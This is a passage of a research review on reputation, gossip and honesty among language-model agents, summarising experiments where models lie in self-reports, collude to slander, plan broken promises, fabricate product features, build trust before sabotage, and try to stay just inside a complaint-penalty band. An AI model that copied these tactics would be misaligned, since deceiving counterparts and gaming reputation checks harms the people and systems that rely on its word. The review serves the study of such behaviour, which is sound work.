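In the proof for gossip, donors help anyone with no refusal on record and refuse everyone else, and recipients truthfully report what donors did. This strategy has a gap, because a donor that refuses an agent with a bad record gets a refusal on its own record, and later donors then refuse it. The donor would do better to help, which is the same paradox as in image scoring. The equilibrium holds if agents ignore complaints from anyone with a bad record, as under simple standing, and if agents with bad records stop helping.

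The recipient's payoff is the same whatever it reports. Telling the truth is an equilibrium only because lying gains the recipient nothing, and the same indifference let honesty drift away in the 2016 simulations. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everyone remains an equilibrium, and that cooperation breaks down if all recipients lie. Their experiments therefore test whether language models will report honestly without an incentive to do so.

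#### Eight models, with and without gossip

The experiments used the stakes of the running example, with γ = 0.99. Nine copies of a model played 36 rounds, enough for each pair to meet once and for each agent to be the donor four times. The instructions described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and said that the game would continue indefinitely. The recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a message of up to 150 words.

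The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, were four chat models and four that the paper counts as reasoning models. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last two columns come from a separate test in which donors could also post their own account of what they had done.

| Model | Helped, no gossip | Helped, gossip | Helped, gossip and self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
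| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, although the results for Gemini and Qwen3 varied widely between runs. Some models seemed to understand why gossip mattered. When agents knew that the game would end after 36 rounds, the four reasoning models helped at most 2% of the time even with gossip, while GPT-4o Mini helped 96% of the time. When γ was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek's reasoning model stopped helping altogether and o4-mini almost did.

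Cooperation also depended on whether the agents knew what the messages meant. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 and the agents weren't told what the digits meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% once the agents knew that 1 meant approval, though Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 still did worse than with written gossip. An operator that uses bare scores should therefore publish what they mean.

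In a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their goods, DeepSeek's reasoning model supplied high quality 99% of the time when buyers posted reviews and 11% of the time without reviews.

#### Slander, collusion and false self-reports

Recipients sometimes lied for no apparent reason. In one case, Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, Qwen3 condemned a donor that had helped and advised others to withhold cooperation from it. Such messages were evidently rare or unconvincing enough for cooperation to survive.

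To test deliberate deception, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always refused to help, falsely praised each other and falsely criticized the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. Agents running on the more capable models compared public reports with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping agents that repeatedly refused.

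No pair meets twice, so an agent cannot learn from its own experience how its next partner will behave. It can still learn which reporters lie, because it knows what it did and can recognize false reports about itself. The public log was also complete and most of its reports were honest, which worked against the colluders. A larger ring of colluders, or one that behaved well before it started lying, would be a harder test.

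The self-reports gave agents a motive to lie, since a donor that refused could claim to have helped. Three models largely stopped cooperating. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% in LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% in Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero in Qwen3. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models. That is true compared with no gossip at all, but letting agents excuse their own refusals greatly reduced cooperation in some.

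The rates of truthful self-reports make the models look more honest than they were, because a donor that helped has no reason to lie about it. If donors always reported their help truthfully, LLaMA 4 Maverick lied about every refusal, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 about nearly two thirds, Gemini about a third, and even o4-mini about half of its few refusals.

In one run, Qwen3 refused to cooperate in the first round but claimed that it had. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but reasoned that later agents would be unsure whom to believe when neither side had a track record. This was reasonable as a one-off calculation, but all nine agents were copies of the same model, and because every donor refused, none of them earned anything.

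## How do language models judge those who punish wrongdoers?

Public gossip lets agents learn what a donor did, but someone must judge whether the act was good or bad. A language model is an obvious candidate to judge the agents on a register, and the register's norm would then be whatever norm the model applies. Researchers have measured that norm for helping and refusing to help, but not yet for telling the truth and lying.

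### Twenty-one models as onlookers

In the largest test, reported in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models short stories about two people. In each story, the model read whether it had previously thought one person good or bad, and whether the other, the donor, had helped this person or refused. It then had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Sixteen first names make 240 ordered pairs, and with two acts, two reputations, nine contexts and five wordings, that comes to 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of act and reputation.

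The share of "good" answers in each of the four cases describes the model's norm. A strict image scorer would produce 100% for helping a good person, 0% for refusing one, 100% for helping a bad person and 0% for refusing one. For stern judging, the figures would be 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, in the same order. The 2025 preprint by Pires, Samson and colleagues misprints these as the figures for shunning (100%, 0%, 0% and 0%), but the description beside them is right and the published version corrects the numbers. The table gives the results for 12 of the models, from the preprint's supplement.

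| Model | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25% | 97% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 14% | 100% | 30% |
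| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |

The models largely agree about conduct toward good people. Only Llama 2 7B, which approves of nearly everything, does not condemn refusing to help them. There is less agreement about bad people. Most models approve of helping them but are divided over refusing to, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B is close to stern judging. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B mix image scoring with shunning, and Pires and colleagues found no consistent rule in Grok 2 or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

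Newer and larger versions usually lean further toward simple standing. Approval of refusing a bad person rose from 31% to 69% between the two GPT models and from 14% to 62% between the two Claude models. Part of this rise may be leniency, though, because the newer models also approve more often of refusing a good person, which simple standing forbids.

The overall pattern resembles the human one. Yamamoto's participants in Japan also gave good ratings to people who helped a bad recipient, and gave neutral ratings to those who refused. The models had no neutral option, which may partly explain approval rates between 50% and 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often didn't pick either rating, especially when the donor had refused to help, and the figures exclude those answers.

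Changing the names in the story, and with them the apparent gender or region of the people involved, also shifted average approval by up to almost ten points. Context mattered more. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing to help a bad person when the story named a concrete kind of help and stated its cost and benefit than when the story was vague. Since the case files on a register would presumably be concrete, the figures in the table may overstate how favorably a model would judge punishers there.

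### What such verdicts would do to a population

Pires and colleagues then worked out how much cooperation each norm would sustain. In their model, 100 players play the donation game with the running example's stakes and error rates. Each player always helps, never helps or discriminates. Everyone watches every encounter and adopts the language model's verdict on the donor. Players compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever earns more, but occasionally switch strategy at random. Cooperation is measured as the share of encounters in which the donor helps, averaged over the long run.

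When all players hold the same opinion of each player, this share is about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. Stern judging probably does better than simple standing because lenient players spread less easily under it. By the earlier rule of thumb, a population of 100 is large enough for selection to hold them back under stern judging but too small under simple standing.

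Most of the language models fall between 0.5 and 0.75. GPT-4o is close to simple standing but does worse than that would suggest, because it excuses a fifth of refusals to help good people. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro do well despite following no clear rule.

A calculation from the running example helps explain this. An agent that helps a recipient instead of refusing gives up 0.99 but gains 4.80 times the difference between the judge's approval rates for helping and refusing. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if its approval rate is more than about 21 percentage points higher than that of refusing. For an agent to benefit from both helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, the difference must be above this threshold for good recipients but not for bad ones.

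Of the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 meet both conditions. Grok 2 misses by one point and Gemini 2.0 Flash by three. With Llama 2 7B as judge, agents would do best to refuse to help anyone. With any of the other 17 as judge, a self-interested agent would do better to help a known offender than to punish it.

#### When each agent has its own judge

The ranking reverses if players form private opinions and never compare them. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm then falls almost to zero, because players who disagree about a recipient also disagree about anyone who punished it. The norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to image scoring and mostly ignores the recipient's reputation, so it sustains moderate cooperation whether opinions are shared or private. As newer models move toward simple standing, cooperation therefore improves when opinions are shared but declines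 when they are private.

A register with a single judge would correspond to the public case. A market in which every agent asks its own model would be closer to the private case, and perhaps worse, because the judges would follow different norms as well as make separate mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku approves of 14% of refusals to help bad people, and Llama 3.3 70B approves of 83%. If their verdicts vary independently from case to case, the two would disagree about nearly three-quarters of punishers. Pires and colleagues assumed that one model advises everybody and that everybody follows its advice, so they didn't model such mixtures. They note that nobody has yet tested whether people would follow the advice.

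### Telling the judge what to aim for

Pires and colleagues tested whether instructions can change the norm in Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They added each of four instructions to the same stories. The table shows the average change in approval, in percentage points.

| Instruction to the judge | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Universalisation: consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged this way | −19 | −10 |
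| Empathising: consider what you would have done in the donor's place | −8 | +6 |
| Signalling: consider whether the verdict clearly rewards cooperation and discourages its opposite | −14 | −16 |
| Motivation: the verdict can affect whether others help, and the goal is to maximise cooperation | +12 | −9 |

When the prompt named maximum cooperation as the goal, all four models moved toward image scoring, even though it sustains about half as much cooperation as stern judging when opinions are shared. Gemini 1.5 Pro had been one of the three judges that made it worthwhile to refuse help to a known offender. Under this instruction, its approval of helping known offenders rose from 62% to 87% and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%, so refusing was no longer worthwhile.

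Empathising had the opposite effect on Phi-4, raising its approval of refusing to help a bad person from 53% to 84%, enough to make refusal worthwhile. But it made Llama 3.1 8B stricter with everyone. Under universalisation, that model's approval of helping a good person fell from 85% to 2%.

None of the instructions explicitly stated a norm. An operator who wants stern judging would more likely write the rule into the prompt than rely on a model to derive it from a goal. These results don't show how faithfully a model would apply a written rule.

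### Judging conduct in groups

Agents often address several listeners at once, and some of those listeners may be liars. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to groups of three and then tested two newer models as judges. In their game, each player may contribute 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by R and split equally among all three. With R = 2, everyone earns 1 if all contribute. If one player contributes nothing, that player earns 1.33 and the other two earn 0.33 each.

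Wei and colleagues searched all combinations of norm and action rule and found 128 that kept cooperation high and stable even when R was as low as 1.1. In all of them, players contribute when both partners are good, and a player in good standing holds back when exactly one partner is bad. Holding back must count as good under the norm, although it also hurts the good partner. The equivalent in speech would be an agent withholding useful information from a channel because one of its two readers was a known liar. The theory leaves open what to do when both partners are bad, since this seldom happens where nearly everyone cooperates.

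GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each possible act 50 times between September and December 2025. The prompt labeled the two acts X and Y to avoid loaded words, and reminded the models to consider how an act treats people of different status. Both models still came close to image scoring, approving of contributions and disapproving of holding back almost regardless of the partners' reputations.

Two fuller prompts partly changed the verdicts. One summarised what the leading eight norms have in common. The other described the aim as finding rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and presented withholding as a sanction that can be acceptable. Under both, the models approved less often of contributing when both partners were bad, and more often of holding back. But they approved of holding back against a single bad partner, the case where the theory requires approval, in only a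 minority of runs.

The motivation instruction and the second prompt both give cooperation as the goal, but only the second prompt, used in the three-player test, explains that a refusal could serve that goal. This difference may matter, since even recent models seem to need that explanation.

### Punishers who pay, and people who report

Agents can also sanction an offender by paying to harm them or by warning others. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested the first of these with agents built on GPT-4o. The agents saw a player keep a whole $10 stake and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Other agents then decided how much money to entrust to punishers and non-punishers. The amounts didn't differ significantly until a prompt made the agents consider what kind of person their partner was, after which they sent punishers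 22% more. People in the original experiment had also trusted punishers more. Both experiments tested punishment of selfishness rather than lying.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or tells the hospital, the regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two samples of people rated the doctor's character on a six-point scale. Both people and models rated the doctor higher for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, by 1.23 points in the smaller human sample and by 0.62 to 2.61 points in the models.

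People suspected more hostility in a doctor who reported than in one who kept quiet, while the models' hostility ratings differed little or inconsistently between the two. Four of the five models also gave hostility less weight than people did when rating character. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found the same charitable reading of motives in Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but did not ask these models to judge character.

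A judge that seldom attributes malice to accusers may accept slander too readily, so a register should treat accusations with caution. In Wu and Shi's work on a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, the model explained in its own words why an employee had reported colleagues. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a wish to harm them, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. This suggests that a register should give the judge information about any rivalry or earlier dispute between accuser and accused, since the judge may not consider one unprompted.

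The colleague is guilty in every version of the story, so neither study shows whether models can tell a true accusation from a false one.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have asked language models to judge an agent that lies to a known liar or refuses to deal with one. The results on refused help are a poor substitute, because a model might well approve of refusing to deal with a liar and still condemn lying to the liar.

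The method of Pires and colleagues would suit such a test. Each story would have a speaker, a listener, and a record showing that the listener had been honest with a third agent or had lied to it. The speaker would tell the truth, lie, refuse to deal, truthfully warn another agent, or pay to have the listener fined. Each act would appear both as a favour and as part of a profitable deal, with the speaker in good or bad standing, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 cases. With 1,000 varied prompts per case, the difference between two approval rates would be accurate to within about four percentage points, and the total of 40,000 prompts would be slightly fewer than Pires and colleagues used. The judge should also be able to answer "no change".

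For favours, the 21-point thresholds above would show whether a model's verdicts support honesty, but the thresholds for deals are higher. In the earlier example, an agent gives up about 1 by turning away a liar, and a good name is worth 2.95. Refusing the liar is therefore worthwhile only if the judge's approval rate for refusing is about 35 points higher than for dealing honestly with the liar and about 69 points higher than for cheating it. Among the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 70B preferred refusing a bad person to helping one by at least 35 points, and the stories it judged were about favours.

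Some of the warnings in the test should be false, with and without a visible motive for slander. In some stories, the judge should get a transcript instead of the record and have to work out who lied. Several models should judge the same cases, because the right norm for a market depends on how often its judges disagree.

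## Does a reputation for honesty change what language-model agents say?

A judge's verdicts keep agents honest only if the agents respond to them. The theory relies on the sanction that a bad reputation can lose an agent business. An agent may also become more careful simply because it knows others can see what it does, and it may copy what the agents around it say, true or false. An operator needs to know which effect is at work, because telling agents that a register exists will change little if they respond only to lost business.

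### Broken promises without a record

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, break their word when nobody keeps a record. The models played six one-shot games in groups of three to five. The prompt explained the rules, stated what every player, including the model, had announced, and asked for the model's actual move. Players could break their announcements with no consequences beyond the game's payoffs.

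On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, but many of these departures harmed nobody. For example, in the El Farol game, the bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. A player who said they would stay home can go without harming anyone if the bar stays uncrowded. When a harmless gain like this was available, the models took it 72.9% of the time. When they could gain at the group's expense, the closest match to the black lie in the running example, they did so 38.4% of the time.

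The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and told each model to maximize its payoff, so some models may never have treated the announcement as a commitment. Ratings of the models' reasoning support this. GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 broken promises for how clearly the model's reasoning showed that it knew it was breaking a promise, and for most models, the majority of cases showed little or no awareness. A penalty for lying can hardly deter an agent that doesn't connect its move with what it said.

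### Ten rounds with trust scores

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make their own promises and play the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. After seeing what the others had announced and done, each agent rated their trustworthiness from 1 to 5 with a short comment. It read its own ratings before planning the next round. The experiment had 126 conditions, 18 with a single model and 108 with two, and each ran 20 times.

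The table shows the games in which groups of a single model broke the fewest and the most promises.

| Model | Fewest broken promises | Most broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol) |

The game affected agents' honesty at least as much as the model did. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others gains little. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each does best by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. An agent's record of honesty in one kind of interaction is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in another.

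Judging by the models' private plans, most broken promises were deliberate. Where promise-breaking was most common, more than 90% of the broken promises followed a plan to announce one move and make another. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or everybody loses. Only 4.5% of its broken promises there were planned. The models generated the text of these plans, so the plans may not reveal what drove their choices.

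A false announcement could benefit the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and each earned 2.99 per round. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many, but they promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2.00. A score based only on honesty would rate the two groups about equally badly.

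Some agents grew more honest over time. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. In a game where players contribute to a common pool, both Claude and GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly every promise to breaking at most one in ten. But GPT-5.2 never improved in the Diner's Dilemma, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma it went from breaking 10% of its promises to breaking more than 30%. Every group kept trust scores, so the experiment can't show that the scores caused the improvements. The agents also saw their payoffs, and may have learned from those that lying gained them nothing.

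#### Honest but no more cooperative

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced that they would order the expensive dish and did so. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but each agent still earned 2.00, a third less than if everyone had ordered the cheap dish. A norm that judges only statements would not penalize the agents at that point, because they had learned to be honest about their selfish choices.

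Llama did much worse in mixed groups. A lone Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round against their 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others promised to do the same, but they then ordered the expensive one. It earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama could see after each one who had broken a promise. The gaps were much smaller in the other games.

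Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and bind nobody. The rules of a register should therefore specify which statements count as promises. Ratings seem to need explaining too, since some models in the ALIGN experiments cooperated far less when nobody had told them what a rating meant.

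### Showing agents who has lied

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents that could see a record of their neighbours' lies with groups that could not. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini managed industry and weapons for up to 40 turns and could attack their neighbours to seize resources. Industry and weapons also wore down a shared environment, and if it ran out, every agent lost. Each turn, agents declared whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some runs, the prompt summarised how often each neighbour's declarations had matched its actions. In some runs, it also gave the agents permission to lie.

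Without permission, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% with permission. The record of truthfulness barely changed the overall rate of lying, but it made agents less likely to promise peace and then attack, which was rare in every setting (0.4% to 2% of declarations). No run with the record ended with the environment exhausted, compared with 13% of runs without it.

Most of the false declarations were threats that the agent didn't carry out or carried out against somebody else. The researchers counted every mismatch between declaration and action as a lie, but some may have been changes of mind, because the situation could change before the attack. The record therefore seems to have discouraged the lies that most directly betrayed the listener, but the evidence comes from rare events in one model.

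#### A good name as an asset for liars

An agent can also build a good reputation in order to exploit it. In Ellawela (2026), *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, GPT-5.1 agents played 188 games of Avalon, in which a few players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. In most of the games, agents had a memory of earlier ones. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on the other players, which they read before the next game.

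In a series of 50 games among the same five agents, the two with the most favourable notes after game 20 received 46% more places on mission teams in later games than the two with the least favourable. The difference was 38% when players' choices of themselves were left out. This is only a correlation, and the agents had little reason to rely on these reputations. The program drew new roles at random for every game, so a player's loyalty in one game was no evidence of its side in the next. Some agents noticed this, and one warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

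The games can't show whether a reputation makes agents honest, because the prompts told the saboteurs to deceive. Saboteurs used trust by letting early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 five-player games at medium and high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. In a matched comparison, saboteurs won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

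### A penalty built on complaints

In these games, everyone could eventually see who had lied. In a marketplace this is rarely possible, because only the seller knows what the product contains. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, therefore based a penalty on customer complaints, which can be observed.

The simulated market used catalogue data from 3,350 real brands. The merchants were GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The fabrication rate is the share of a merchant's added features that its product did not have.

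The merchants were told to list only genuine features but were also under pressure to beat competitors, and their fabrication rates were still 63% to 80%. Rewording the instruction rarely helped. The exception was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty, which lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini. With the same warning, the rate was still 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

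These rates partly reflect contradictory prompts. One version told merchants that their only objective was to be more attractive than their competitors. Another told them to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to include the instruction to be honest. Merchants under ordinary commercial pressure might lie less.

#### How the penalty works

Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a star rating, and merchants with better ratings sell more. In each round, the reputation recovers part of the way toward 1 and then drops by

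m × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ the rate that the marketplace tolerates and m the basic severity. The factor λ determines how much severity rises with reputation.

The tolerance band protects honest merchants. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and τ is about 7.5%, so a merchant that never lies normally loses nothing. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. They lost 11% of their sales when the researchers removed the band, 9% under a strong flat penalty and 4% under three established rating methods.

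The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so they are less likely to complain when misled. With λ at about 3.6, a complaint rate ten points above the band lowers a merchant's reputation by 0.1m if it has no stars and by 0.46m if it has five. The larger penalty compensates for misled buyers being 4.6 times less likely to complain about the five-star merchant. Yang and colleagues had to assume how much scrutiny declines, because a marketplace can't tell which buyers were misled. The rising penalty would be most useful against agents like the Avalon saboteurs, who build trust before betraying it.

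The extra severity applies only to complaints above the band, so a trusted merchant can still tell some lies without penalty. Suppose one in five buyers complains after being misled by a five-star merchant. If a share f of the merchant's added features are false, its complaint rate is 0.2f + 0.05(1 − f), which stays within the band until f reaches one sixth. Models were bad at exploiting this. When the researchers explained the band to merchants and told them to stay just inside it, the merchants overshot, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and their ratings collapsed.

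#### Did the merchants become more honest?

The penalty protects buyers even if merchants keep lying, because merchants with low ratings sell less. To find out whether the penalty also changed what merchants said, Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market. In two of them, lying carried no penalty because the merchant's rating stayed high whatever it claimed.

| Penalty | Note in the prompt | Effect on the fabrication rate |
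|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | General advice to review the listing | Between 2 points lower and 4 points higher |
| Yes | The same general advice | Almost none beyond the advice alone |
| Yes | After a fall in rating, an instruction to reverse the last change | 17 to 62 points lower than with free lying and general advice |

The last row shows restraint when the instruction stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run. It was 57 and 62 points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, which had lied the most, and 17 and 34 points in the two closed models.

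Losing sales alone had almost no effect on the merchants. They adjusted their behavior only when a note told them that their latest change had hurt their rating and sales and that they should undo it. The learners in *The Reciprocity Gradient* had similar trouble connecting an act with a later reward. Fabrication stayed near 50% even when every prompt included a rule explaining how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales.

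Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience, because the note didn't mention honesty. The comparison doesn't settle this, because no version of the market gave merchants the note without the penalty. Merchants may have just obeyed the instruction to undo their last change. If so, a register could get the same result if it showed an agent which statement had damaged its reputation, though this would require knowing which statement it was.

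### Knowing that others will see

Being watched might affect agents even if no sanction follows. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against strangers. They told the model in half of the prompts that future partners would see its choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous. Models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their choice was public, and ordinary chat models 3.9 points more often. No further rounds followed, so the models could only have been responding to the idea of an audience or to the sanctions they expected from it.

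The models also responded to their partner's reputation, shown as a score from −5 to +5, as in the 1998 model. Reasoning models cooperated with high scorers 53 percentage points more often than with low scorers, and chat models 37 percentage points more often. But when their choice was anonymous, reasoning models sometimes betrayed a partner with a perfect score more often than one scoring a point lower. The game tests cooperation rather than truth-telling, so models may respond differently to an audience when they can lie.

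### Which effect did each experiment isolate?

The table lists what the researchers varied in each experiment, since only a factor that varied can show an effect.

| Experiment | What varied | Effect isolated | How the record judged agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Game, model, group size | None | No record |
| *When Agents Lie* | Game, mix of models | None, since every group kept scores | Each agent's own opinion |
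| Bhandary and colleagues | Record shown or hidden | Sanctions and being watched, combined | Truthfulness alone |
| Ellawela | Memory, reasoning effort | Neither sanctions nor being watched | Each agent's own notes |
| Yang and colleagues | Penalty, note after a fall in rating | Sanctions, which worked only with the note | Complaints alone |
| Jung and colleagues (*SODE*) | Public or anonymous choice | Being watched, for cooperation only | Image scoring |

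No experiment isolates imitation, though it probably played a part in several. The merchants saw their rivals' listings and were pressed in the prompt to match them. In *When Agents Lie*, each agent read the earlier announcements before making its own. A proper test would keep the record and the penalty the same and vary only how honest the other agents were. If imitation is strong, a register would work well where most agents are already honest and badly where most listings are inflated.

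None of the experiments tests a second-order norm either. The simulated buyers had no reputations, and the record in the sustainability game counted every false declaration equally, regardless of who heard it. Agents in the trust-score games had enough information to excuse a broken promise to a known promise-breaker, but the reported analysis doesn't separate those cases. A researcher could add a second-order norm to the merchant experiment by giving buyers records of false complaints and not penalizing merchants that refuse to serve the worst offenders. The experiment would then test whether merchants refuse only those buyers and stay honest with the rest.

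The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. No published test of lying under reputation seems to cover the models of late 2026. More capable models might better understand the value of a good reputation, but they might also be better at choosing when to exploit one. All the listeners were other agents or simulated buyers. Developers train and test honesty mainly in conversations with people, so an agent might be less honest with other software, and none of these experiments tested for that.

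### Does an agent have a self that a reputation can bind?

A well-designed record may be useless if the name on it doesn't belong to anything lasting. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that language-model agents have this problem. They list eight conditions that reputation needs. The party with the reputation must have a lasting identity, behave consistently, meet others repeatedly, remember what happened and suffer from sanctions. Its conduct must be visible, a new identity must be hard to get, and others must learn from its punishment. People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body that persists, can suffer and is hard to replace.

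Agents differ in four ways, according to Hu and colleagues:

- An agent is an assembly of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing its name.
- A new prompt can give the same model a very different character.
- The model doesn't change with use, so an agent can forget a punishment when somebody clears its memory.
- Anyone can copy an agent cheaply, and an operator can replace a disgraced one within seconds.

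A high score may then belong to a name whose current behavior has little to do with the conduct that earned it. Hu and colleagues compare this to the difficulty courts have had assigning responsibility to people with dissociative identity disorder. They want to replace reputation with preventive controls, such as continuous monitoring and automatic restrictions on agents that depart from their declared behavior.

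The merchant experiment partly supports them. When the note appeared in the prompt only in the round after a fall in rating, merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered and the note was gone.

However, indirect reciprocity doesn't require the agent itself to learn. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, individuals who refused to help didn't change their behavior, but they left fewer offspring. Similarly, an operator whose agent keeps losing business has a reason to reconfigure or replace it, and other agents can use its record to avoid it in the meantime. The sanction must therefore matter to whoever chooses the agent's configuration.

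Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works for services with an identifiable operator. They expect it to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail when an agent has no owner. They answer the objection that companies have reputations without bodies by saying that every company has people behind it with money and jobs at stake. By that reasoning, an agent whose owner stands to lose money can have a reputation too. The dispute is therefore about whether registers can keep owners attached to their agents.

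#### Cheap names and changing parts

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) concludes from an economic model that reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent when its controller can abandon an identity cheaply enough. The running example gives a rough threshold. An agent that lies every time it speaks and then registers under a new name for a fee F earns 5 − F per pair of turns, while an honest agent earns 4, so lying is worthwhile whenever the fee is below 1, the gain from a lie.

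A register could also give newcomers a bad reputation until they have told the truth once. A new name would then be no better than a disgraced one, but an honest newcomer could lose up to 5 if it had to listen before it had spoken. Hu and colleagues cite an older result by Friedman and Resnick that points to the same dilemma. When members can change names freely, a community must either treat newcomers worse until they prove themselves or let cheats return without penalty.

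Because an agent's parts can change, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes tying its identity to fingerprints of its model and behavior, a cryptographic key and a person who is liable for it. Hu and colleagues also favor tying identity to configuration, with a new evaluation and a reputation reset after every change. But it is hard to decide which changes should count. If every new memory counted, agents could never build a reputation, but if only a new model counted, an operator could make an honest agent lie by rewriting its instructions without resetting its reputation. Basing the owner's reputation on the conduct of all its agents would avoid the problem, because changing an agent's parts wouldn't change its owner.

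#### Adding a legal owner

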